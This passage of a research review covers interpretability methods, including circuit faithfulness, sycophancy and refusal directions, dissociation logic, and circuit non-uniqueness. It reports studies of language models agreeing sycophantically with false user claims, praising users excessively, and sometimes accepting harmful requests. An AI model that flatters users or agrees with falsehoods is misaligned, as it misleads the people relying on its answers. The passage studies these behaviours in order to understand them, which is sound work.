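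Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by mixing tasks on purpose. One task was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". Another was *entity binding*, in which the model reads that the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, and must then complete a sentence about what box D contains. They measured the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in the full model $G$ as

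$$f(C, G) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the model's raw scores for the correct answer and for wrong answers. $m(G)$ is the gap in the full model, $m(C)$ is the gap when activity from an altered prompt replaces all activity outside the circuit, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the gap when it replaces all activity in the model (the fully ablated model). A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it matches the fully ablated model. The score is above 1 if the circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, and below 0 if the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model.

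Rai and colleagues searched for circuits in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 600 examples at a time and keeping the top 5% of edges. They tested each circuit on 200 new examples of each task.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

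The circuit for each task is nearly useless on the other task, which suggests that the model handles the two tasks differently. But the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. A researcher who had only the mixed circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

The mixed circuit shares 28% of its edges with both single-task circuits, 15% with only the arithmetic circuit and 55% with only the entity-binding circuit. The other 2% appear in neither. So the search mostly combined parts that it would have found by searching on each task separately, rather than finding a general process that serves both tasks.

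The same thing happened in other models and with other pairs of tasks. In GPT-2 Small, Rai and colleagues paired the completion of a repeated sequence with *indirect object identification*, in which the model should complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to a store, and John gave something to" with "Mary". The circuit found from repeated sequences alone scored −0.47 on the name sentences, while a circuit found from an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both. Uneven mixtures also worked. Once the name sentences made up 30% of the data, the circuit was 88% as faithful to them as a circuit found from those sentences alone.

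The result depends on how the algorithm estimates the edges' effects. With a cruder approximation, seven of nine mixtures showed the pattern. The mixture of arithmetic and entity binding did not. Its circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic and 0.08 on entity binding, so it in effect covered only arithmetic. Rai and colleagues also ablated edges directly, which is slower but avoids the approximation. This was feasible only for GPT-2 Small on one pair of tasks, where the mixed circuit was again faithful to both (0.84 and 0.46). They conclude that the search can produce a circuit that combines mechanisms, though it does not always do so, and that the combination cannot be detected from faithfulness. The size of the circuit probably matters too. The Llama model has about a million edges, so a limit of 5% allows some 50,000, and a much tighter limit might produce a circuit that favours one task.

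### Variants of a single task

A single task may already involve several mechanisms. This is a more practical concern than combining clearly different tasks, which few researchers would do by accident. To test for it, Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of people or objects, or the kind of name, but keeping the rule for the correct answer the same. They then found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others.

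A circuit from variant $i$ failed to transfer to variant $j$ if it did worse on $j$ than $j$'s own circuit by more than a noise threshold. To set the threshold, they repeatedly resampled the test examples and measured how much a circuit's score varied by chance. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both circuits transferred | 43 |
| Only one transferred | 86 |
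| Neither transferred | 7 |

The 86 one-way pairs are hard to interpret. The researchers gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a list of eight objects in boxes and asked about one of them. On questions about the eighth object, the eighth-position circuit scored 0.93 and the first-position circuit scored 0.27. But on questions about the first object, the eighth-position circuit scored 1.22 and the first-position circuit scored 0.80. The two positions might use different mechanisms that overlap, or the eighth might use everything the first does and something more. Only the second reading is compatible with the model using a single mechanism, more fully for some questions than for others.

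Rai and colleagues therefore treat the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred as their strongest evidence. Four involve indirect objects. In all three models, for instance, a circuit found with names like "Mary" failed on labels like "Person X", and vice versa. The other three involve the last position in the list of boxes. None came from arithmetic or sequence completion, so changing a task's surface form does not always change the circuit.

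In three of the seven pairs, one of the two shortfalls exceeded the threshold by at most two percentage points, and a few such narrow failures could arise by chance among so many comparisons. The circuits in these pairs also shared many edges. Their overlap (shared edges divided by all the edges in either circuit) was between 0.30 and 0.48, compared with 0.58 for circuits from two halves of the same variant and about 0.03 for random sets of edges. Circuits with different parts can also perform the same computation. The experiments therefore show clearly that the standard search can miss a mixture of mechanisms, but they provide weaker evidence about how often ordinary tasks contain one.

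### Sorting the examples first

The remedy that Rai and colleagues propose is to group the examples before searching for circuits, so that the averaging happens only within groups. They call the approach Data-driven Circuit Discovery, and their version of it works as follows:

1. For each example, compute the score of every edge and mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total.
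2. Compress these patterns of marks, which can have a million entries, to 20 numbers per example.
3. Use a standard clustering algorithm (k-means) to group examples with similar patterns.
4. Run the usual search separately on each group.

The algorithm receives no task or variant labels. When the researchers gave it a mix of name sentences and repeated sequences from GPT-2 Small, it made seven groups, four with only name sentences and three with only sequences. Circuits from the sequence groups were highly faithful on sequences but scored near zero on almost all name sentences. The reverse held for the name groups. When the researchers split the examples at random as a control, each group contained both tasks and its circuit was faithful to both, as in the earlier mixtures.

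The method also did well on the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit had transferred. All of the indirect-object examples and 87–99% of the entity-binding examples fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants, while random splits produced some separation of this kind in two. But for the other 129 pairs, the clustering was not consistently better than random splitting.

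Within a single task, the usual statistical rule for choosing the number of groups gave too many, so the researchers set the number to match the variants they had made. Someone studying a new behaviour would not know that number. The same scores form the groups and select each group's circuit, so some difference between the circuits is built in. The circuits' faithfulness on new examples is more independent evidence. If the scores misjudge which edges matter, both the groups and the circuits will be wrong. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses. A researcher still has to work out what the examples in a group have in common, and there may be no simple description.

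### Sycophantic and genuine agreement

The categories within sycophancy are harder to separate than addition and boxes. Some researchers have extracted a single "sycophancy" direction from a model, and others have studied flattery or agreement alone. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the label covers one mechanism by separating cases where the model agreed and was right from cases where it agreed and was wrong.

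| | The model's answer is right | The model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The model agrees with the user** | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| **The model disagrees** | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees, the reply counts as sycophantic agreement. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion, so that ignorance would not count as sycophancy. They treated praise of the user ("You are brilliant") as a third behaviour, which could accompany a right or a wrong answer.

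They then looked for a direction for each behaviour in nine sets of arithmetic and factual questions. Let $h(x)$ be the model's activity at a given layer after example $x$. Let $D^+$ be the examples with the behaviour and $D^-$ those without it. The *difference-in-means* direction is

$$w = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x).$$

The cosine of the angle between two such directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In layers 2 to 10 of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. The model's activity there separated agreement from disagreement but not the two kinds of agreement. The directions began to diverge around layer 10, and by layer 25 their cosine was about 0.07. After layer 30 they partly converged again.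 The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both, with a cosine below 0.2 in every layer. The researchers found similar patterns in four other models.

At first sight, this suggests that the model starts with a general tendency to agree and later splits it in two. But a single agreement signal could produce the same numbers. Suppose that activity contains a vector $A$, added when the model agrees and subtracted when it disagrees, and a vector $T$ at right angles to it, added when the user's claim is true and subtracted when it is false. With equal numbers of examples in the four cells of the grid, the formula gives a direction proportional to $A - T$ for sycophantic agreement and $A + T$ for genuine agreement. Their cosine is

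$$\frac{|A|^2 - |T|^2}{|A|^2 + |T|^2}.$$

This cosine is 1 when the model does not yet represent whether the claim is true, and 0 when the truth signal is as strong as the agreement signal. The measured cosines therefore fit a model that has one way of agreeing and separately represents whether the claim is true. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

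### What separate steering shows

To find out whether the model uses these directions separately, Vennemeyer and colleagues added a multiple of each one to the activity at one layer,

$$h' = h + \alpha w,$$

and measured how often each behaviour occurred. A positive $\alpha$ should increase the behaviour and a negative one should reduce it. Averaged over the layers of the Qwen3 model, steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points and changed the most affected other behaviour by only 1.0. For genuine agreement the figures were 8.7 and 0.4, and for praise 9.3 and 0.4. Selectivity was weaker in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where steering praise changed it by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

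The evidence for a separate mechanism is stronger for praise than for the two kinds of agreement. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Turning up a single tendency to agree would have increased sycophantic agreement but not genuine agreement, which was already at its maximum. Turning it down would have reduced genuine agreement but barely changed sycophantic agreement, which was already near zero. The researchers found the same pattern when they increased sycophantic agreement and decreased genuine agreement, so a single tendency could explain those results. Praise could have risen when they increased sycophantic agreement, but it hardly changed.

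A harder test avoids part of this problem. On questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions, the unsteered model agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its replies and with true ones in 6.2%. Steering sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as the most affected other behaviour, and the ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9. In longer conversations where a user kept pressing a false belief, steering along the sycophantic direction made the model give in an average of 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine direction. But both directions increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively. These results give some evidence that the two kinds of agreement can be changed separately, but much less cleanly than the main experiment suggests.

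Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed the other behaviours' directions from the model's activity and could still detect and steer the remaining behaviour in later layers. This rules out that the steering worked only through a component common to the directions, but the behaviours could still have a common cause earlier in the network. For example, an early signal that the user wants approval might lead to both praise and false agreement, through paths that divide before the layers at which the researchers steered. Separate steering shows that the two behaviours can be changed independently from some point on, so suppressing praise there need not reduce false agreement. To find a shared cause, researchers would have to change earlier activity and see whether both behaviours change.

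Successful steering along a single direction is weak evidence for a single mechanism. Earlier researchers steered sycophancy with one direction, and Vennemeyer and colleagues cite a result by Nora Belrose that explains how this could work even if sycophancy has several parts. A direction computed from examples that mix several behaviours overlaps with the direction for each of them, so adding it shifts all the behaviours together.

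### Other ways to divide sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by apparent motive rather than by what the model says. Drawing on a human personality questionnaire, they define three modes: agreeing to preserve harmony, to win approval and to avoid conflict. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure. Each situation came with either a neutral instruction or instructions to adopt one of three personas matching the modes.

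A language model that read only the replies sorted them into five classes with only 57.8% accuracy, whereas simple probes of the network's internal activity separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards. The personas came from different instructions, so differences in wording could explain some of this separation. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test without personas, using situations written to encourage each mode, and probes still reached 96.7% accuracy. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the situations also differed in wording, and they acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the text.

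The three modes mostly use the same attention heads, although the paper's abstract describes "distinct attention circuitry". Of 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for the harmony mode than for the other two, and none mattered selectively for seeking approval or avoiding conflict. The modes also shared a strong direction and differed mainly in weaker ones. Adding eight directions for the approval mode to neutral activity recovered 98% of that mode's effect on behaviour, but removing such directions from a sycophantic run changed the output by less than 7%. These results are the best evidence in this work for the objection about shared causes, because the modes are easy to distinguish in the network's activity yet share much of the mechanism that produces them. The results come from a single model, and the researchers did not try to steer it from one mode into another.

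An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025), suggested that sycophancy might be a combination of directions for traits such as agreeableness and emotionality. In their preliminary measurements, the sycophancy direction was most similar to the extraversion direction. They had not yet tested whether changing the traits changed sycophancy.

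Praise is also a broad category. The 2025 experiments on agreement and praise did not distinguish deserved praise from flattery, so the direction labelled "sycophantic praise" might be a direction for praise in general. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by estimating how much praise a user's contribution deserves, given its quality and the user's expected ability, and counting only the excess as sycophantic. For example, praise that would be appropriate for a five-year-old who solves a simple sum would be excessive for an engineer.

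On new examples, the measure ranked an excessive reply above an acceptable one about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for a general-purpose language model acting as judge. However, the labels came from two of the researchers, and two schoolteachers who independently labelled replies agreed with them only moderately. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning but in 0.3% of replies about chemistry, a difference that an average over all subjects would not show.

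These divisions are compatible because they classify different aspects of a reply. A reply that wrongly agrees with a user could belong to any of Jain and colleagues' three modes, and it could contain deserved praise, undeserved praise or no praise. Even if the categories in one division match separate directions, the other divisions could still be correct, and those categories might need to be split further.

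### Harmfulness and refusal

Researchers can also confuse two categories that usually occur together. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a dataset of typical requests is not enough to distinguish a model's representation of harm from its decision to refuse. Earlier researchers found a single direction that controls refusal, and several assumed that it also represented harm.

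Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by examining the model's mistakes: harmful requests that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded activity at two places in the input, the end of the user's request and the end of the formatting text that follows it and marks where the reply should begin. At each place they averaged the activity for refused harmful requests and for accepted harmless ones. They then scored the mistakes by which average they resembled more:

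$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}).$$

When the model accepted a harmful request, its activity at the end of the request resembled its activity for other harmful requests. By the end of the formatting text, it resembled the activity for other accepted requests. For harmless requests that the model refused, the activity changed from resembling that for other harmless requests to resembling that for other refused requests. A researcher who recorded only at the end of the formatting text, as earlier studies had, would have seen activity grouped by refusal and might have called it harmfulness. Removing the formatting text also reduced refusals of harmful requests, from 96% to 58.9% in one Llama model and by smaller amounts in two other models.

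To test the directions causally, Zhao and colleagues added a question after each harmless request, such as whether the request could cause harm. Answering "no" meant that the request was harmless, and a positive answer meant that it was harmful. Without steering, the model answered "no". Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change this to a positive answer, but steering along the refusal direction did not. The refusal direction can still affect the model's behaviour, since it caused refusals when the researchers left out the extra question. It therefore seems to control whether the model declines a request, without changing whether the model treats the request as harmful.

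Zhao and colleagues also computed the harmfulness and refusal directions separately for different risk categories. The refusal directions were similar across categories, while the harmfulness directions varied more. "Harmful" may therefore cover several representations that lead to much the same refusal.

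## Different results that do not mean different mechanisms

Zhao and colleagues found two representations where earlier researchers had assumed one. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. If they divide a behaviour finely enough, damage or a change of task will affect some of the divisions more than others, and they may conclude that each division has its own mechanism. Psychologists have argued for decades about when such differences justify that conclusion, and the same question now arises with circuits in language models.

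### Single and double dissociations

A *single dissociation* occurs when brain damage or an experimental manipulation affects one task but not another. H.M.'s operation, for instance, left him unable to remember the drawing sessions but still able to improve at drawing. This pattern alone is weak evidence for two mechanisms, because the affected task may just be harder. A car with a failing engine may stall on steep hills but run well on flat roads, even though the same engine powers it on both.

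A *double dissociation* adds a second case with the reverse pattern. In *State trace analysis*, Ashby and Bamber (2022) give an example from memory research. Damage to the hippocampus impairs memory for events but not for skills, and damage to the striatum does the opposite. Difficulty alone can't explain both results, because the harder task should suffer more in both cases. Neuropsychologists therefore often infer two systems. Ashby and Bamber describe this reasoning as treating a system as a black box, so that if one box performed both tasks, breaking any part of it would impair both.

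In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), Plaut challenged this reasoning with a simulation. Some patients with brain damage read concrete words such as "chair" much better than abstract words such as "truth", and others show the reverse. Plaut trained one artificial neural network to produce the meanings of both kinds of word from their spellings. Some of its connections ran forward from spelling to meaning, while recurrent connections fed activity back and could help complete a partial meaning.

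McClelland and Lupyan explain the result in *Commentary on Thomas*. Concrete words had more semantic features in the simulation, so they benefited more from the recurrent connections and depended less on the forward ones. Damage to the forward connections therefore mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete words. The network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word, although the usual reasoning would infer a separate module for each kind.

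The double dissociation was still informative, because the two sets of connections contributed in different proportions. But naming them after the words they affected most would be a mistake, like calling a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor". Random damage within a single set of connections could also produce either deficit, so two patients with opposite deficits might have damage to the same pathway.

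Chance can also produce double dissociations. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett describe a network that has a single route and a single mechanism but still shows apparent double dissociations. They attribute these to the tails of the bell curve of the network's performance. By chance, a few cases will do much worse on one task, and a few on the other. Neuropsychologists who look for patients with strikingly selective deficits are likely to pick cases from those tails.

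Modellers disagree about how far such examples generalise. Some have concluded that fully distributed networks do not produce genuine double dissociations. If so, finding one would at least suggest some specialisation within the system. Chater argues that no abstract principle lets researchers reliably infer the structure of the mind from a double dissociation, so they have to judge each case on its merits and alongside other evidence.

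### State-trace analysis

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out that a single process can produce a double dissociation. Suppose that people differ only in how strongly their brains respond to sound. A patient whose brain responds too weakly detects 30% of faint sounds but ignores 90% of distracting ones. A patient whose brain responds too strongly detects 90% and ignores 30%. A healthy person in between scores 90% on both tasks. Each patient is impaired on one task and normal on the other, which is a double dissociation, even though the patients differ only in how strongly their brains respond.

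Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter criterion, the *reversed association*. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, define it as two scores changing in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. A third patient who scored 50% on both sound tasks would complete the pattern, because this patient does worse than the healthy person on both tasks, while the first two patients differ from each other in opposite directions on the two tasks. One variable could not produce all four people's results if each score only ever rises, or only ever falls, as the variable increases.

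State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, applies this idea to a whole experiment:

1. Measure two kinds of performance in several conditions, usually by varying at least two things.
2. Plot each condition as a point, with one measure on each axis.
3. Check whether all the points could lie on a single monotonic curve, which is one that never switches between rising and falling.

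Suppose that a single variable $\theta$, such as the strength of a memory, determines both measures, so that $x = g_1(\theta)$ and $y = g_2(\theta)$. If both always rise with $\theta$, then

$$y = g_2\big(g_1^{-1}(x)\big),$$

which means that $y$ always rises with $x$. The researcher doesn't need to know either function. Changing the scale of a measure, for instance by taking logarithms, moves the points but keeps their order, so it cannot change the conclusion.

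The table shows three possible results of an invented experiment. People study words once or three times and take a test immediately or the next day. The recognition scores are the same in all three results, but the recall scores differ.

| Condition | Recognition | Recall: same order | Recall: tie | Recall: order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, next day | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Once, immediately | 80% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
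| Three times, next day | 90% | 35% | 30% | 25% |
| Three times, immediately | 95% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the "same order" column, recall rises whenever recognition does, so memory strength alone could explain all the results. Waiting a day lowers recognition by 20 points and recall by 10 after one study session, and lowers recognition by 5 and recall by 35 after three. This difference doesn't establish two mechanisms, because such interactions can depend on the scale of the measures, and here recognition may have little room left to improve.

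In the "order reversed" column, recognition rises by 10 points between the two middle conditions while recall falls by 15. Elsewhere the two rise together. This pattern is a reversed association, and a single variable can explain it only if one of the measures changes direction as the variable increases.

The "tie" column contains an ordinary single dissociation, because moving between the middle conditions affects recognition but not recall. *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool* (Dunn, Kalish and Newell, 2014) argues that such a result has no evidential value. One variable is enough if the true difference in recall is slightly above zero, but not if it is far enough below zero. Finding more dissociations of this kind would not add evidence.

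Measurements are noisy, so researchers need a statistical test. In *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) used one that finds the set of points closest to the data with the same order on both measures, then checks by resampling whether the remaining misfit is larger than chance would produce. They reanalysed data from nine papers on reasoning and 28 on category learning. Supporters of two separate processes had cited all of these papers as evidence.

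In one of the reasoning experiments, people judged whether arguments were logically valid. Time pressure made them rely less on validity and more on whether the conclusion was believable. On a state-trace plot, the four kinds of argument fell very close to one rising curve. How strong each argument seemed to people could therefore explain all the results, even though the effect of time pressure appeared to reveal a fast intuitive process and a slow deliberate one. Stephens and colleagues found that much of the evidence for two kinds of reasoning, and most of the evidence for two systems of category learning, disappeared under this analysis.

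The method can also give evidence for more than one variable. In an earlier experiment on category learning, Dunn and colleagues varied the amount of practice and the delay before feedback. When they told people only whether each answer was right or wrong, the points departed significantly from a single monotonic curve, but they detected no departure when they gave fuller feedback.

### Criticisms of the method

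Ashby and Bamber object to the assumption that performance rises or falls steadily with the underlying variable. In their example, people learn to sort objects that vary on two dimensions, such as size and angle. One task depends only on size and the other depends equally on both. As people shift their attention towards size, they steadily improve at the first task, but they improve at the second only until their attention is evenly divided, and then get worse. Attention is the only underlying variable, but the plotted curve rises and then falls, so the usual test would indicate more than one variable. Researchers could instead check whether the points lie on any single curve, but they would need many more conditions to distinguish a bent curve from scattered points.

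Ashby had questioned this assumption in an earlier critique, and Dunn and colleagues replied in 2014 that it follows from construct validity, because a score that sometimes falls when the thing it measures rises is a bad measure of it. This is a good reply for recall as a measure of memory strength, but it is less convincing for attention, which affects sorting scores even though they were never meant to measure it.

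A single curve also doesn't prove that only one variable is at work. Dunn and colleagues give an example in which people say whether they saw a faint light. Performance depends on how well they can see it and on how readily they say "yes". Plotting hits (correctly reporting a light) against false alarms (reporting one that wasn't there) can reveal both variables. But suppose that the researcher plots the proportion of correct answers against $q$, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. If half of the trials contain a light, then

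$$\text{proportion correct} = \frac{1 + q}{2},$$

so the points always form a straight line, whatever the two variables do. The researcher would have hidden one of them by choosing two scores that carry the same information.

Even a correct count of the variables behind a set of results does not establish how many mechanisms produced them. Ashby and Bamber give the example of a cannonball's flight, which depends on two variables. One person might describe it as a single process that obeys Newton's laws, another as two processes that set the ball's speed and direction, and a third as two processes of horizontal and vertical motion. All three descriptions are reasonable, and no plot could show which is right. Dunn and colleagues agree that the method cannot count cognitive systems, because psychologists have not defined "system" precisely enough. Kadlec and van Rooij add that a reversed association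 does not show that two processes are independent, because the pattern can occur even when one depends entirely on the other.

### Many circuits for one task

Interpretability researchers meet a similar problem when they compare circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou and colleagues tested what happens when researchers divide a copying behaviour by how common the words are. A language model reads five words, then a target word, then ten unrelated words. It then sees the first five words again and has to predict the target. The rule is the same whether the words are common or rare, so the division should not matter.

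They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a control condition that drew on all four. They then ran ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' pruning algorithm, on five open Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used three fresh sets of words per model for each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

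At first sight, the models seemed to copy common and rare words differently. Circuits for words in the same frequency band shared more connections than circuits for words in different bands. The difference was small (0.013 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1) but statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer ones. A researcher who had defined "copying rare words" and "copying common words" as two behaviours could easily have reported two mechanisms.

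To test this reading, Makou and colleagues took the connections that ACDC had selected for only one band, added them to a core of connections common to all five bands, and measured how much accuracy improved. If the extra connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly on their own band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the connections' own band.

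Repeating the search also gave different circuits for the same band. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three extractions, although the circuits performed equally well on one another's test data. Only 1–2% of the connections specific to one band appeared every time. When several connections can do the same job, ACDC may keep any of them, and a small change in the words can affect which one it keeps.

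The core common to all five conditions recovered, by itself, 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. A looser core of connections found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. This helps explain the uneven transfer in the largest model. The smaller circuits for common words probably left out connections that help with all words but matter more for rare ones.

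Makou and colleagues also took a model's activity at the final position from a run on one band and inserted it into a run on another. In the four larger models, the prediction followed the inserted activity at least 94% of the time, and crossing between bands made almost no difference. However, this worked best in late layers, where the activity may already encode the answer, so it is weaker evidence about how the models find the answer.

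### Testing components or connections

Most circuit studies would have missed this variation because of how they test a circuit. *Source-level evaluation* keeps every outgoing connection of any component that contributes at least one connection to the circuit. *Edge-level evaluation* keeps only the connections that the algorithm selected. If an attention head sends its output to 50 later components and the circuit includes one of those connections, a source-level test keeps all 50 and an edge-level test keeps one.

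The choice of level greatly affected the measured accuracy of the core common to all five conditions, which was between 51% and 99% at source level but between 12% and 62% at edge level. The gap grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest. A source-level test can make an incomplete circuit look almost complete, because the connections that the algorithm discarded still contribute much of the accuracy. It also makes circuits with different connections look more alike than they are.

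### Whether the tests could have found a difference

Finding no specialisation means little if the tests could not have detected any. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small networks on a task with two rules. After one cue, the network had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the later attention heads impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the MLP layers did the opposite. Before searching for circuits, the researchers had confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in those six networks.

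| | Word-frequency bands | Two-rule task |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of circuits within a condition | 0.39–0.80 | 0.79 |
| Overlap of circuits between conditions | 0.37–0.76 | 0.21 |
| Benefit to other conditions, as a share of own benefit | 81–97% | −6% |

In all six networks, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. Rai and colleagues got a similar result with arithmetic and entity binding, where circuits from one task largely failed on the other. However, the six networks were tiny and their task was built to require two routes, so the control doesn't show that the same tests would detect competing mechanisms that developed naturally in a large language model.

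The main result has other limits. In every model, connections specific to one band helped more on their own band, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the replacement activity they used, since the advantage disappeared when they set ablated activity to zero instead. But zeroing also reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for an advantage to appear. The tests could not reliably detect advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. They also treated each connection as one unit across all positions in the text and did not examine features inside components, so specialisation could exist at particular positions or in those features.

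The study covers one family of models and two tasks. In the second task, subject–verb agreement, a model chooses "is" or "are" when a noun of the opposite number separates the subject from the verb. Circuits again transferred well between bands, but those for rarer words were not consistently larger, so the link between rarity and circuit size seems particular to copying. Makou and colleagues also tried a different search algorithm, but only on copying. It selected largely different connections, and the circuits again had no consistent advantage on the band they were found in.

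The one real effect of word frequency was that the models' predictions settled later for rare words, about 78–90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61–72% for common words. So the models processed rare and common words differently but, as far as these tests show, did not use separate circuits for them.

### Degeneracy and non-unique explanations

Biologists call it *degeneracy* when structurally different parts can do the same job. If either of two pathways is enough for a behaviour, destroying one may not change the behaviour, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the destroyed pathway is not involved. If they instead search for a sufficient set of parts, they may find one pathway in one experiment and the other in the next, and wrongly conclude that the mechanism has changed.

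Makou and colleagues distinguish degeneracy in the model itself from two other reasons why circuits might differ: the search for circuits may be unstable, or several small subsets of the same network may each be sufficient. Their results directly support both of these other reasons, and are consistent with degeneracy in the model but don't establish it. Two circuits could be independent routes to the same behaviour or different selections from one heavily redundant network. To find out which, researchers would have to ablate several circuits and see which combinations of damage the behaviour survives.

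The same components can also perform different computations. Makou and colleagues cite work on indirect object identification in which an attention head kept its general role but carried different internal signals when the wording of the prompt changed. Researchers who compare lists of components can therefore miss a real difference in mechanism as well as infer one that doesn't exist.

Méloux and colleagues examined the problem more thoroughly in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They borrowed *identifiability* from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and assumptions determine its parameters uniquely. They asked whether a network's behaviour and internal activity likewise determine a unique explanation of how it works.

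They trained very small networks on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output, and looked for the sequence of logic gates that each network implemented. Even a simple function can be computed in several ways. For example, "A or B, but not both" can be computed as "(A or B) and not (A and B)" or as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". The two formulas always give the same output but use different intermediate steps.

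In one strategy, Méloux and colleagues found a circuit and then worked out its algorithm. In the other, they proposed an algorithm and then looked for it in the network. Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several acceptable interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network's internal activity under causal tests. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

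Nobody can repeat this exhaustive check on a large language model. The Pythia experiments suggest that circuits are not unique at larger scales either, but this evidence concerns only which connections a circuit contains. It doesn't show whether the algorithm is unique, because a transfer test compares outputs and cannot distinguish two algorithms that give the same answer to every test prompt.

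## Dividing continuous behaviour into units of time

Most of the experiments described so far were already divided into episodes, such as a sentence for a language model to complete or a star for a patient to trace. A mouse exploring an empty box speeds up, turns, rears up and drops down again without such divisions, so a researcher or an algorithm has to determine when one act ends and the next begins. Neuroscientists need these times because they look for the neural activity that accompanies an act by aligning their recordings to the moments when it starts.

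### The effect of a misplaced boundary

Suppose that an algorithm finds $N$ occasions on which a mouse begins to rear, at times $t_1, \dots, t_N$, and that $r(t)$ is the activity of a neuron. The average activity at a delay $\tau$ from the start of a rear is

$$\bar r(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(t_i + \tau).$$

Fluctuations that have nothing to do with rearing tend to cancel out, while activity that regularly accompanies the start remains.

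Errors in the start times blur this average. If the neuron fires a 100 ms burst at the start of every rear, but the algorithm's errors are spread evenly over 400 ms, the average will show a burst a quarter of the true height that seems to last up to 500 ms. Recording more rears makes the curve smoother but does not remove the blur.

A badly placed boundary can also create a neural correlate. Suppose the neuron's activity simply tracks the height of the mouse's head, and the algorithm tends to place boundaries where a rearing mouse is at its highest. Its average activity will then peak at the boundary, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the neuron helps to start a new act.

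### How MoSeq finds syllables

Motion Sequencing, or MoSeq, divides recordings of an animal into *behavioural syllables*: short, recurring units of movement such as a turn, a pause or a rear. Berman (2018), in *Measuring behavior across scales*, describes the kind of model it uses, an autoregressive hidden Markov model. Let $x_t$ be a short list of numbers that describes the animal's posture in video frame $t$, and let $s_t$ be a hidden state, the syllable that the animal is performing. A simple version of the model is

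$$x_t = A_{s_t}x_{t-1} + B_{s_t}x_{t-2} + c_{s_t} + \text{noise}.$$

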